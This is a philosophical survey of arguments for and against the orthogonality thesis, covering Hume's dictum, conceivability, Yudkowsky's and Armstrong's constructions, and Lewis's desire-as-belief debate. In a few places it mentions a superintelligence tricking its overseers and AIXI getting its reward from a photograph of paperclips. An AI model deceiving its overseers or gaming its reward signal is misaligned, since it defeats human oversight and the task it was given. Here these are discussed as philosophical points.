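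Intuition gives mixed support. It seems strange that the Queen could not have existed without sitting on a particular throne. It seems less strange that she could not have come from a different egg and sperm, or that a table made of one block of wood could not have been made of another, as Kripke claimed. deRosset describes how a Humean might argue against Kripke. Someone who examined the Queen exhaustively would find her height, her age and her whole history, but no feature that *necessarily* ties her to one egg and sperm. If every necessity about a thing must hold because of some feature of it, there is no such necessity. But deRosset thinks this observation also supports a crucial premise in an argument for claims like Kripke's, so it does not favour the Humean.

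As deRosset notes, the argument from examining things does not apply to every kind of necessity. We can know that there are no married bachelors without inspecting individual men, because being unmarried is part of what it takes to be a bachelor. Some opponents of free recombination similarly think that having a certain desire is part of what it takes to have a certain belief. Examining a particular believer and finding no mysterious link between the two would not refute them.

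In *From constitutional necessities to causal necessities* (2010), Wilson gives a different argument against the dictum. Humeans accept necessary connections between things that are only partly distinct, such as a whole and its parts, and many accept them between certain physical and mental states, but they deny that a cause is ever necessarily connected to its effect. Wilson argues that, at least for things that science studies, the considerations that justify believing in the connections Humeans accept also justify believing in necessary causal connections. She allows that a Humean can respond, but thinks the response would be implausible and ad hoc.

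More recently, Caulton (2024), in *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, defends a version of the dictum because it is useful for interpreting physical theories. On his version, what exists determines what is possible, because the features of things can vary independently. An old objection is that nothing can be both red all over and green all over. Caulton replies that colour is a single feature that takes one value at a time and can still vary independently of other features. Imagine two agents, each of which could have any of three world-views and any of four final goals. If these features vary independently, there are 3² × 4² = 144 possibilities for the pair. An agent whose only goal is to count sand cannot also have some other goal as its only one, but this is no exception, because a final goal, like colour, takes one value at a time.

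The method also works in the opposite direction, from what is possible to what exists. Caulton cites an argument about distances. If one town is a mile from a second, and the second is a mile from a third, then the third cannot be five miles from the first. Distances between places do not vary independently, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin takes this as a reason to think that paths through space are more basic. Suppose someone discovered a belief that never occurred without a certain desire. By the same reasoning, a Humean could conclude that the belief and the desire were not distinct. This would preserve the dictum but make step 1 of the argument false. So even if the dictum is well supported, a Humean cannot use it to find out whether there are beliefs of this kind, because they must know that first to tell whether the dictum applies.

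### Whether a duplicate of a belief is a belief

Hume's dictum covers things whose type depends on their intrinsic nature. A forger could in principle make an exact duplicate of a banknote, but it would be a forgery, because a banknote has to come from a bank. By Lewis's principle, duplicates of a banknote could turn up anywhere, but not all of them would be money. Whether a state is a belief or a desire might also depend on more than its intrinsic nature.

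Several well-known views imply that they are. According to functionalists, a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. According to externalists, what a belief is about depends partly on its holder's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that people who have lived there all their lives have no beliefs about water, even if their inner states match those of people on Earth. Donald Davidson and others think that beliefs and goals can only be attributed together.

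Lewis's principle implies that the pieces of brain from Ann and Ben could exist side by side in one skull. But Ann's piece may have counted as knowledge of beaches because it guided her walks and her answers to students' questions. If nothing connects it to Ben's piece, it guides nothing, and the skull contains brain tissue but no agent who knows about beaches and wants to count coins.

Lewis's own views make this objection more serious. He identified mental states by their typical causal roles, but he did not think that causal relations are intrinsic. Segal explains that, on Lewis's view, whether striking a match caused it to light depends on patterns across the whole world, so no one could tell by inspecting those two events alone. Segal argues that anyone who accepts Hume's dictum must, to be consistent, agree with Lewis about causation. If so, a functionalist who relies on the dictum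 cannot assume that a duplicate of a belief has the causal role that made the original a belief.

The Humean's best reply is that causal roles are conditional. When someone who wants to stay dry and someone who enjoys getting soaked both believe that it will rain, they satisfy the same conditional description: each would take an umbrella if they wanted to stay dry, and leave it behind if they wanted to get wet. This description mentions desires without requiring any particular one. A functionalist could therefore accept that a belief's role involves desires and still think that the belief can occur with any of them. The Humean can keep Ann's whole belief system, with its connections to planning and action and the laws of nature that govern it, and change only the goal it serves, instead of combining isolated pieces of brain.

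The reply succeeds unless some belief's role includes an unconditional link to a desire. For example, perhaps no state could count as the belief that one is in agony unless it tended to make its holder want the agony to stop. The dictum does not help us decide whether such beliefs exist. If none do, the Humean can establish free recombination by describing how a belief system could serve different goals, and the dictum adds very little to the argument.

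### What the laws of nature allow

Even when the recombined being would be a real agent, the argument shows only that it is metaphysically possible. Segal gives the example of striking a match. The dictum allows the match to fail to light with all the oxygen still in the room, or the striking to be followed by a blaze that destroys the house, but the actual laws of nature rule out some of these outcomes. deRosset quotes Hume's remark that "Any thing may produce any thing" and takes it to imply that a turnip could directly produce Richard Nixon. If the sand-counter is possible only in this sense, its possibility is no reason to expect that anyone could build one.

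Caulton makes the same distinction in his defence. He argues that things can vary independently in what he calls "kinematical" possibility, which allows that the laws might have been false, and leaves aside "dynamical" possibility, which is possibility given the laws of motion. So even if his defence succeeds, it does not show that any combination of beliefs and goals is physically possible.

A Humean can fairly reply that Bostrom's thesis requires only metaphysical possibility, though this reply is of little use to someone who wants to know which artificial agents engineers could build.

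A more ambitious reply is that the matter in a brain could perhaps be in almost any arrangement at a given moment without breaking a law, including one that makes up an agent with Ann's knowledge and Ben's goal. Many laws limit how things develop but not how they can be arranged at a given time. Newton's laws, for example, determine how planets with certain positions and speeds will move, but do not limit the positions and speeds they start with. If the same is true of brains, the argument comes closer to showing that such an agent is physically possible. But some laws do limit what can coexist at a single moment, and even a permitted arrangement might be one that no natural or engineering process could reach, or one that would fall apart within a second.

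### From one moment to the next

The argument so far concerns a mind at a single moment. To support stable goals, it must also work over time. Hume's dictum applies to successive moments as well as to things that exist at the same time. A mind at nine o'clock is distinct from a mind a minute later, so according to the dictum any kind of mind could follow any other. An agent that cares only about sand could be followed a minute later by one that cares only about music, with no cause for the change.

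Suppose an agent has one of three final goals at each of four successive moments. There are then 3⁴ = 81 sequences of goals, and the goal stays the same throughout in only three of them. According to the dictum, all 81 are possible. The dictum gives no probabilities, so it does not imply that a stable goal is unlikely, but it also gives no reason to expect a goal to last.

A Humean can point out that the three constant sequences are among the possibilities. In one of them, an agent always learns a great deal and always wants to count sand. If the orthogonality thesis for stable goals requires only that such an agent be possible, recombination seems to meet that requirement.

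But a sequence of this kind might be a series of coincidences. An agent's goal is stable in the relevant sense if, because of how its mind works, the agent would have kept the goal whatever it had learned, within some range. Lewis's answer was roughly that laws of nature are the simplest and most informative patterns in what happens, and that causation depends on laws. If so, there could be a world where agents of a certain type regularly keep their goals while they learn, and where this regularity is a law or follows from one. Those agents would keep their goals because of how their minds work, in the only sense of "because" that Lewis recognised.

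This answer supports the claim that stable goals are metaphysically possible, at least for a philosopher who shares Lewis's view of laws. But the same reasoning also allows a world where it is a law that every agent that learns enough about music comes to care only about music. The dictum does not settle which of the two worlds is more like ours. To argue that goals would last in our world, a Humean needs a claim about how minds change. Sinhababu defends such a claim, the principle "Desire Out? Desire In!", but it covers only human beings and only changes produced by reasoning.

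## The case from conceiving and constructing possible minds

The principle that separate things have no necessary connections does not settle whether beliefs and goals are separate. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often leave such principles aside and describe the minds themselves. Some imagine a brilliant agent with an odd goal, find no contradiction, and conclude that the agent is possible. Others explain how someone could build the agent, or how it would reason step by step. People often conflate these two arguments, though they can fail for different reasons. The imagined agent may involve an unnoticed contradiction, while the construction may work only if planning and goals were already separate parts.

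Bostrom appeals to both conceivability and construction within a page. He writes that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence that wants only to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. Shortly afterwards he adds that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. This begins a constructive argument, since it concerns how the agent would work.

### The space of possible minds

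Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains had the same layers and the same types of neuron, and someone who saw the two brains side by side might not know whose was whose. Bostrom also borrows an example from Yudkowsky. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive, as if her attractiveness did not depend on the observer's mind.

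The picture of human minds as one cluster in a large space of possible minds is a good answer to people who reject the paperclip maker because nobody could find such a life satisfying. Their reason applies only to human minds. But the size of the space is no reason to think it contains any particular combination of intelligence and goal.

Yudkowsky tries to get such a reason by counting possible minds. If a full description of a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions. Each one is a chance for the claim that some mind has a certain property to be true, and for the claim's denial to be false. He grants that the argument would apply equally well to any property, but he still gives it weight.

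This counting argument deserves less weight than he gives it. A million bits can also encode about 10^301,030 fractions, each written as a pair of whole numbers, but none of them gives exactly 2 when squared, because the square root of 2 is irrational. Counting candidates helps only if we already have reason to think that the property is possible.

Yudkowsky gives a more mechanical version in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. Suppose a mind accepts an argument, and its acceptance consists in a transistor putting out +3 volts at a certain moment. Someone could build an almost identical system in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. He argues that for any physical system that does one thing, someone could specify another that does the opposite, so no argument persuades every possible mind.

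This is convincing about physical systems in general, but the orthogonality thesis is about highly intelligent ones. In another example from the same essay, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A reasoner with ordinary starting assumptions gives the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red, while one with different assumptions can follow the same rules of probability and get 2/7. Both minds are possible, but the second will lose many bets if most barrels resemble the samples people draw from them. Similarly, a mind with a trapdoor under every important conclusion would plan badly, though a single grey man might do little harm. A critic can therefore accept that the trapdoor is possible and still doubt that a mind altered to have any given goal would be as capable as before.

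### Conceivable at first and conceivable on reflection

The argument from imagination depends on how well imagination tracks possibility. Many philosophers regard Stephen Yablo's 1993 article on this subject as a watershed, according to the outline *Yablo's "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?"* (2021). To conceive of something in Yablo's sense, a thinker has to imagine a situation in which it is true, and failing to rule it out is not enough.

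David Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, distinguishes what is conceivable at first sight from what is ideally conceivable, meaning that it would survive any amount of good reasoning. A flying pig is conceivable in the first sense and almost certainly in the second, but some mathematical claims are conceivable only in the first. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power. This seemed at least conceivable until 1966, when two mathematicians found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Euler's conjecture could never have been true, but he could not have known this from how it seemed to him.

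People can also easily misdescribe what they have imagined. Someone in 1900 could have pictured a crowd of mathematicians applauding a proof of Euler's conjecture. As Chalmers points out about similar cases, this is only imagining evidence that the claim is true. Readers who picture the paperclip maker may make the same mistake. They may imagine it buying steel, hiring chemists and outwitting its competitors, but a clever human with a generous customer would do all of this too. The thesis requires an agent that does these things and wants nothing except paperclips for its own sake, and picturing its factories could not show that it has no other final goals.

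An imagined mind might contain a hidden contradiction. Bertrand Russell used the example of a village barber, himself a man of the village, who shaves all the men there who do not shave themselves, and no others. He is easy to picture, and the contradiction appears only when someone asks who shaves him. If he shaves himself, then he doesn't, and if he doesn't, then he does. A similar question might reveal a contradiction in the paperclip maker. Suppose that great scientists have to pursue questions with no foreseeable use, and that nobody does this well without caring about the answers for their own sake. Then a brilliant scientist that cared only about paperclips would be as impossible as the barber, though just as easy to picture.

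Yudkowsky's reply to this example is that a critic who expects the agent to neglect electromagnetism, because it only wants to stare at paperclips, is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. If the agent plans as well as the critic, it will see that research leads to more paperclips and will do it. This reply is strong as long as the agent can estimate the value of open-ended inquiry. An agent that first has to calculate whether each question is worth asking might be slower than one that is simply curious, but it could save time by adopting a habit of inquiry, as a busy person might make a rule of reading for an hour a day. If it would drop the habit when the habit stopped helping, it still wants only paperclips. So the supposed contradiction depends on the claim that no habit can replace curiosity, which nobody has shown for every possible mind.

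### Necessities that reflection cannot find

Good reasoning alone may not expose every impossibility. Saul Kripke argued that water is necessarily H₂O, although chemists had to discover this by experiment. An ancient Greek who thought of water as a simple element made no logical mistake. But on Kripke's view, water could not exist without hydrogen, and the Greek could really conceive of only a different liquid that looked and tasted like water.

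Yablo (1998), in *Textbook Kripkeanism & the Open Texture of Concepts*, describes a "good news - bad news" lesson that many readers have drawn from Kripke. The bad news is that people can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. The good news is that these mistakes follow a pattern, in which people notice a real possibility and misdescribe it.

Suppose scientists discover that understanding what suffering is like consists partly in being averse to it, just as being water consists partly in containing hydrogen. Then nobody could fully understand suffering and care only about paperclips. But if the good news holds, the reader who seemed to imagine such an agent was still imagining something possible, perhaps a machine that has no aversion to suffering but whose inner states resemble that understanding and predict people's behaviour just as well.

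This substitute doesn't support the claim that any complete set of beliefs can go with any goal, because the machine lacks one of the beliefs. The orthogonality thesis survives, however, if the machine predicts and plans as well as an agent with the real understanding. Bostrom defines intelligence as a skill, so anything with that skill is intelligent, whereas a liquid can behave like water at the dinner table without being water. Kripke's cases therefore count against the thesis only if the substitute would be less skilful.

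### The alien who pays for paperclips

The constructive argument describes how an agent would reason instead of asking us to picture the agent. In Yudkowsky's example, an alien pays people a million dollars for each paperclip. They have to answer two questions: how many paperclips would a given plan produce, and how could they find a plan that produces many? Both are factual questions that need no new kind of intellect. People would keep growing food, because starving workers make no paperclips. If the alien offered a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip, people would care more about the answers, but the questions would stay the same.

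Yudkowsky then imagines an agent that asks the same questions without being paid, because it wants paperclips. Let *N* be the number of paperclips a plan would produce. Someone who wanted only the money would rank plans by 1,000,000 × *N*, and an agent that wanted only paperclips would rank them by *N*. If building a factory now would yield 2 million paperclips, and spending a year on metallurgy first would yield 5 million, both would choose metallurgy. Multiplying every *N* by a million doesn't change the ranking, so the payment doesn't help find the best plan.

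The example is persuasive because the unpaid agent needs only reasoning that people could already do. Yudkowsky describes the paperclip maker as built entirely out of factual questions. It never asks whether its own way of deciding is justified, so it has no opinion about this for an argument to correct. When it considers rewriting itself, it asks how many paperclips the new version would produce.

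The argument relies on the assumption about separate parts when it removes the payment. The people who solve the alien's problem learned to plan by wanting food, friendship and their parents' approval. The example shows that a mind with human goals can answer questions about paperclips. To conclude that a mind without those goals could answer them as well, we have to assume that the ability does not depend on the wants that came with it. This seems obvious for arithmetic, since a pocket calculator has no wants. It is less obvious for deciding which of a thousand half-understood facts deserve attention, which people may do partly by feeling that some of them matter.

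### Replacing the goal of a planner

Armstrong makes a similar point about designs. If programmers build a machine that maximises expected utility, they can replace its utility function, the list of values it works from, and the machine will predict and calculate exactly as before. He calls the thesis trivially true of such machines. In an earlier draft, he described the utility function as "packaged neatly and separately" from the part that calculates. Armstrong openly assumes this separation and does not claim that all minds have it. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings generally do not have it.

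The assumption is less damaging than it looks, because the thesis needs only one suitable agent for each goal. It would be enough if machines of this type could be highly intelligent. A critic has to argue that they could not, perhaps because any planner with a detachable goal would be too slow.

Armstrong's example of a highly intelligent machine of this kind is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2005. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it has observed, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the act with the highest expected reward. Suppose only two programs fit its observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that pulling the left lever brings a reward of 1 under the shorter program and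 nothing under the longer one, while pulling the right lever brings nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer. The expected rewards are then 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left.

No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs ever produce an answer. Armstrong mentions computable variants that come close to its performance, though they too need enormous resources. He argues that someone can tie a reward signal to any measurable goal by rewarding the agent when the world meets the goal and withholding reward otherwise.

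But an agent that makes paperclips for a reward wants the reward. If AIXI could get the same signal by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the sensor, it would have no reason to prefer real ones. Armstrong's draft had allowed any utility function. One commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only functions of its own sensory data, because it has no fixed description of the outside world that a goal about paperclips could refer to. Armstrong promised to rework the argument, and the published paper uses reward signals instead. The revised argument shows that arbitrarily great planning skill can be directed at any measurable task, but not that any such task could be the planner's final goal.

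Armstrong's other idealised planner avoids this difficulty. He imagines a vast computer outside the universe that calculates future events and advises an obedient agent inside it. The agent's goal can be about the world itself, because the computer's predictions are about the world. Armstrong again assumes that prediction and goals can be separated, since he gives prediction to the computer and the goal to the agent.

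Yudkowsky argues that such idealised agents still pose a problem for critics. Theorists can write down exact formulas for agents of unlimited size that pursue any given goal. As of early 2017, the best specifications of agents that could also reason about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential. If a problem of size *n* took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, a problem of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion. Anyone who thinks all artificial intelligences will end up valuing all thinking creatures must hold that engineers could make such formulas efficient for that goal but never for making paperclips.

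A critic could defend a more modest claim, that some goals are hard to learn from. An agent that cared only whether a certain grain of sand was in place a thousand years from now would get no feedback from its goal until then, and so might never learn to plan. The natural solution is to train it on something else and change its goal afterwards, but this works only if the goal can be changed without damaging what it has learned.

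### Joining an adviser to an agent

Armstrong's construction starts instead with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. An agent of ordinary human ability with goal *G* thinks of several things it could do, asks the Oracle what would result from each, and does whatever would best achieve *G*. He argues that the agent and the Oracle together make up a superintelligent system with goal *G*. So anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have this goal must hold that nobody could build an Oracle.

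As he describes it, the human-level agent has to think of the options itself. If a plan involves 20 decisions with ten choices each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and an agent that asked the Oracle about a million of them every second would need about three million years to get through them all. To perform at a superhuman level, it has to ask the Oracle which plan would count the most sand, so the Oracle does the planning as well as the predicting. The argument thus assumes that a general planner could use its skill to serve a goal it doesn't share.

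This assumption is weaker than the assumption that any planner's goal can be replaced, and everyday life supports it. A weak chess player who follows a computer's advice plays at a superhuman level, and her reasons for playing stay the same. It is harder to say whether she and the computer are one agent. If the Oracle has a final goal of its own, such as giving accurate answers, two agents with different goals are cooperating, and the superhuman planning belongs to the one that doesn't want *G*. A critic who cares about what a single mind can be like may therefore be unconvinced, but whether there is one agent or two hardly matters for predicting what such a system would do.

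Armstrong also proposes a machine with two parts. A person with a gun to his head will do almost anything he is told, and the gun does not make him less intelligent. So a designer could combine a capable planner that wants to survive with a simple program that measures progress towards *G* and threatens to delete the planner if there is none. This argument does not require planning to be separable from final goals, because the planner keeps its own final goal of survival. It requires only that planners can adopt new instrumental goals, which is undisputed. But it is doubtful that the machine has *G* as a final goal, since the part that plans wants only to survive.

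### What a denier must accept

For any goal *G* that no highly intelligent agent could have, Armstrong lists what follows:

- No efficient algorithm with goal *G* can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal *G* and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society with a million years, vast resources and deep knowledge of artificial intelligence would also fail.
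- A human society with great resources that was highly motivated to achieve *G* could not achieve it.
- The same would be true of any alien society.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could produce a highly efficient intelligence that follows *G*.
- No evolutionary pressures could produce one either.

He finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the one about a society achieving *G* contradicts everything we know about human nature. He notes that the later claims follow from the first and show how strong it is. But this also means that a critic who can justify the first claim doesn't need to defend the others separately. Someone with a good argument that no efficient agent could have *G* should expect the designers to fail, just as someone who knows that the square root of 2 is irrational should expect a million-year search for a fraction equal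 to it to fail.

The claim about the unlimited designer has a further weakness. The designer would want whatever agent best promotes *G*, and that agent need not want *G* itself. An owner who cares only about profit may do best by hiring a manager who cares about the product. So the designer could achieve its aim without producing the agent that the thesis requires.

Armstrong is right that a human society could achieve almost any feasible goal if it had to. He adds that a threat could motivate the designers, but people who make paperclips to avoid destruction pursue them as a means. He can count paperclips as the society's goal because he uses "goal" loosely. In his sense, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that always ends up making ice cream has ice cream among its goals. His claim is very plausible on that definition.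 But if a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, a critic can agree that the society would make the paperclips and deny that they were its final goal.

Armstrong's second list concerns superintelligences that people might build. Anyone who denies the thesis must accept that no one could repurpose a superintelligence's planning abilities, that it would always be able to trick its overseers, and that random errors in construction would never produce the goals said to be impossible. A commenter on Armstrong's draft replied that a single hypothesis could account for many of these claims. Perhaps no system can improve itself beyond a certain point without a kind of philosophical ability that also leads it to one particular goal. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, and asked why the hypothesis would not work equally well with "mathematical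 ability". The commenter had no proof of the hypothesis, but the reply still shows that a long list of surprising consequences may follow from one assumption, in which case the list is at least as likely as that assumption.

### Why the space gives no probabilities

Even if, for every goal, there is a possible brilliant agent that pursues it, this does not establish which goals are likely. Probabilities require a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each region of the space of possible minds.

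*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy 2014) treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. If so, giving each mind the same weight does not settle what proportion of minds have a given trait, because proportions in an infinite collection depend on the order of counting. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. But only a third seem to be even if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, though both lists include every whole number.

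Even if the space contains only a finite number of minds, we still have to choose how to weight them. The table compares three rules for the same three agents, using invented figures. The rule that favours simplicity halves an agent's weight for each extra bit in the description of its goal, and the descriptions here take 10, 13 and 20 bits.

| Final goal | Equal weights | Weights favouring simplicity | Weights by what builders want |
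|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate pi | 33% | 88.8% | 1% |
| Count sand | 33% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Help people | 33% | 0.1% | 99% |

All three agents are possible under every rule. So someone who worries about strange goals can agree with someone who doesn't about which minds are possible, and disagree only about how much weight to give each one.

The best reason to choose particular weights is knowledge of how minds come about. Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, discusses the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt's image of a library of every possible computer program up to an immense length. Both accept that it contains a program far more intelligent than any human. Almost all the volumes are gibberish, and Husfeldt argues that nobody could find the program by going through them one at a time. Häggström agrees, but answers that the library has structure. Evolution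 reached the human brain by small steps, and programmers use their own intelligence to take larger ones. What they find depends on where they start and how they search, so the proportion of volumes with a certain goal is weak evidence about the goal of the first superintelligent program anyone finds.

Armstrong expects the builders of artificial intelligence to aim for a narrow range of possible goals, though they may miss it. In his draft, he proposed a "Bayesian" orthogonality thesis, about what people can predict before they know who will build the first such systems or how. He thought that, as far as anyone knew then, a superintelligence might have more or less any goal. He expected this version of the thesis to narrow as researchers learned more, and to have largely collapsed just before the first real systems appeared, when people would have good reason to expect either the goals the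 designers intended or certain specific errors.

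## The view that some beliefs bring desires with them

The arguments from constructing minds assume that a planner's beliefs put no limit on what it wants for its own sake. Many moral philosophers reject this assumption for beliefs about what is good or what one has reason to do. They think a woman who believes she has a reason to keep her promise has some motive to keep it. If she has none, either she doesn't really hold the belief or she is being irrational.

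### Desires that come from beliefs

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), agreed with the Humeans that a desire lies behind every intentional action, but objected that this leaves open where the desire comes from. Hunger simply comes over people, but a hungry woman who finds nothing appetising in the fridge comes to want to go shopping by thinking. Nagel called this a "motivated" desire. Hers depends on another desire, her hunger, but he argued that a belief alone could also produce one. Suppose a man of thirty realises that he will need money when he is seventy, and starts saving. He wants to provide for his old age, but on Nagel's view we can say so simply because his belief about his future needs has moved him. The desire therefore can't be what gave the belief its power to move him.

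A Humean would reply that the man must already have cared about his future, and that the belief only told him what he needed to do for it. Both accounts predict that he will save. They differ over whether someone could understand his own future needs just as well and be indifferent to them without any failure of reason. Sinhababu's principle, that reasoning changes a desire only if a desire was among its premises, contradicts Nagel's view for human beings.

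In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), John McDowell argued that a virtuous person's conception of her circumstances can be enough to explain what she does. If two hosts notice a shy guest standing alone and only one goes over, a Humean would say that the hosts share a belief but differ in a desire. McDowell would say that the host who stays put may not fully share the belief, because he hasn't grasped what it means for someone to be shy. The host who goes over does want to put the guest at ease, but we ascribe this desire to her only because her view of the situation moved her. She doesn't have to weigh the guest's needs against the conversation she was enjoying, because once she sees the guest this way, the conversation is no longer a reason to stay. This account is hard to test, since whenever someone lacks the motive, McDowell can say that the person's understanding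 was incomplete or that other desires had clouded it.

Those who believe in besires go further and treat the belief and the desire as one state. This is not contradictory, because the state would have two contents. As a belief, it represents the guest as needing company, and it ought to disappear if she turns out to be waiting for a phone call. As a desire, it disposes the host to go over. The man with flu still believes that he ought to help his neighbour but no longer wants to, which seemed to show that there are two states. A follower of McDowell can answer that he no longer sees his neighbour's need as he did when he was well, and that he keeps only a less vivid belief, which he would express in the same words. But then people can have a belief with much the same content without the desire.

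All these philosophers can accept that no one acts without a desire, and the saver and the host each have one. But if certain beliefs must bring desires with them, nobody could believe everything the host believes and care only about counting sand. Free recombination would then be false, even if, as Bostrom suggests, a stronger desire could override the one the beliefs bring.

The conclusion is weaker if, as Smith holds, the beliefs guarantee the desires only in rational agents. Every combination might then be possible, though some of the agents would be irrational in at least one respect.

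### An exact link between desire and belief

David Lewis thought he could refute one version of the view that beliefs about the good motivate. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) describes a university department that must choose between two candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that, all things considered, this would be good. An anti-Humean says that your belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies, much as Hume appealed to calm passions, that you do desire to hire the best candidate, but this desire is a "cold" one.

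The anti-Humean can accept that you have a cold desire and say that it simply is your belief about what would be good, or that it necessarily accompanies that belief. Since beliefs and desires both come in degrees, Lewis proposed a precise version, the "desire-as-belief thesis". It says that a rational agent wants something exactly to the degree that she believes it would be good. If you are 70% sure that hiring Meane would be good, your desire to hire him has a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V(A) be the strength of an agent's desire for an outcome A, and let P stand for her probabilities. Then:

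V(A) = P(A is good)

In this simple version, an outcome is either good or not good, with nothing in between.

Lewis combined the equation with two standard principles of decision theory. According to Bayes' rule, when an agent learns something, her new probability for any claim should be her old probability for it *given* what she has learned. According to the other principle, how much she wants A is the average value of the ways in which A might come about, weighted by how probable each of them is given A. It follows that learning A should not change how much she wants A. The news rules out only possibilities in which A is false, and those were never part of the average. The probability that A is good, however, becomes its old probability given A. So if the equation holds both before and after she learns A, then:

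P(A is good) = P(A is good, given A)

Nothing could then be evidence for its own goodness. Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, gives an ordinary counterexample. John goes to a party only when he feels cheerful, and any party he attends in that mood goes well. His arrival is therefore evidence that it is good that he came.

In *Desire as belief II*, a 1996 sequel, Lewis (1999) used a simpler form of the argument to show that an agent who happened to meet this condition could stop meeting it as soon as she learned something. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that the council will build a new bridge and 1/2 to the claim that the bridge would be good, and thinks that neither has any bearing on the other. A cynical but reliable friend then tells her that the council never rejects a bad bridge. From this she learns only that the council will build the bridge, or the bridge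 would be good, or both.

| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council builds it, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council doesn't build it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council doesn't build it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Probability that the bridge is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
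| **The same, given that the council builds it** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

After the remark, the equation requires her desire for the bridge to have a strength of 2/3. If the council then announces that it will build the bridge, her probability that the bridge is good falls to 1/2. But learning that the council will build it should not change how much she wants it, so her desire stays at 2/3 and the equation fails.

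The equation had already failed when her friend spoke. The remark ruled out only a possibility in which there was no bridge, so it gave her no reason to want the bridge more. Her desire should have stayed at 1/2 throughout.

Weakening the equation does not help much. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the argument also works against versions on which desire and belief are only nearly equal or proportional. If the woman had started with probabilities of 1/10 instead of 1/2, the same remark would have raised her probability that the bridge is good to 10/19, or about 0.53, while her desire for it should have stayed at 0.1. John Collins showed in 1988 that a version without degrees conflicts with plausible rules for changing one's beliefs.

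Lewis concluded that we should keep Bayes' rule and give up the equation. Piller replies that Lewis's argument would prove too much. Nothing in it depends on what "good" means, so it would equally refute the claim that a rational egoist wants whatever she believes is good for her, or that a rational person wants to do what she believes is best by her own standards. Piller thinks even Humeans should accept claims of that sort, because deliberation would be pointless for someone whose conclusions about what to do had no influence on what she wanted.

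### Wanting what would be good if it happened

Huw Price replied to Lewis in 1989 that V(A) should equal the probability that A is good *given A*. In the bridge example, that probability is 1/2 before the remark, after it, and after the council's announcement, so the conflict does not arise.

In his example, he is the only heir of his rich Aunt Agatha, and he imagines that money is his only joy. Her death would therefore be good for him only if there were a fortune to inherit, and there won't be one if there is a recession. Agatha would also hate to die in a recession and would try to hang on through one. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a recession is 1/2, and that her chance of dying this year is 1/5 if there is one and 3/5 if there is not. The probability that her death would be good is then 1/2. But if she does die, the probability that there is no recession is 0.3/0.4,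 or 3/4. News of her death should therefore please him to a degree of 3/4, as Price's proposal implies, rather than 1/2.

Piller objects that, on this proposal, someone who thought that whatever happens is good would want rain tomorrow to degree 1 and also want a dry day to degree 1, which he takes to be inconsistent. But such an optimist is certain that things will go well either way, so it seems right that she wants both equally.

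Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's original equation already implies something close to Price's proposal. From the equation and Lewis's own principles alone, he derives that the probability that A is good must equal the probability that things go well given A. If so, Lewis was not entitled to treat "the bridge is good" and "the council builds it" as independent claims, as in the table. Campbell anticipates a reply based on Lewis's earlier work, which seems to show that no claim's probability could always match a conditional probability in this way. Philosophers dispute that result, but if it is correct, Campbell has only replaced one argument against the equation with another.

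In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that how much a rational person wants A should equal the goodness she expects if A happens. This allows for degrees of goodness, and an example from Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016) shows why they are needed. Two friends have fallen overboard, and you are almost certain that saving either would be good. If your probability is 0.9, Lewis's equation gives your desire to save one of them a strength of 0.9, and your desire to save both can be at most 1, although saving both seems about twice as good. On Broome's account, saving one could have a value of 10 and saving both 20, however certain you are that each would be good.

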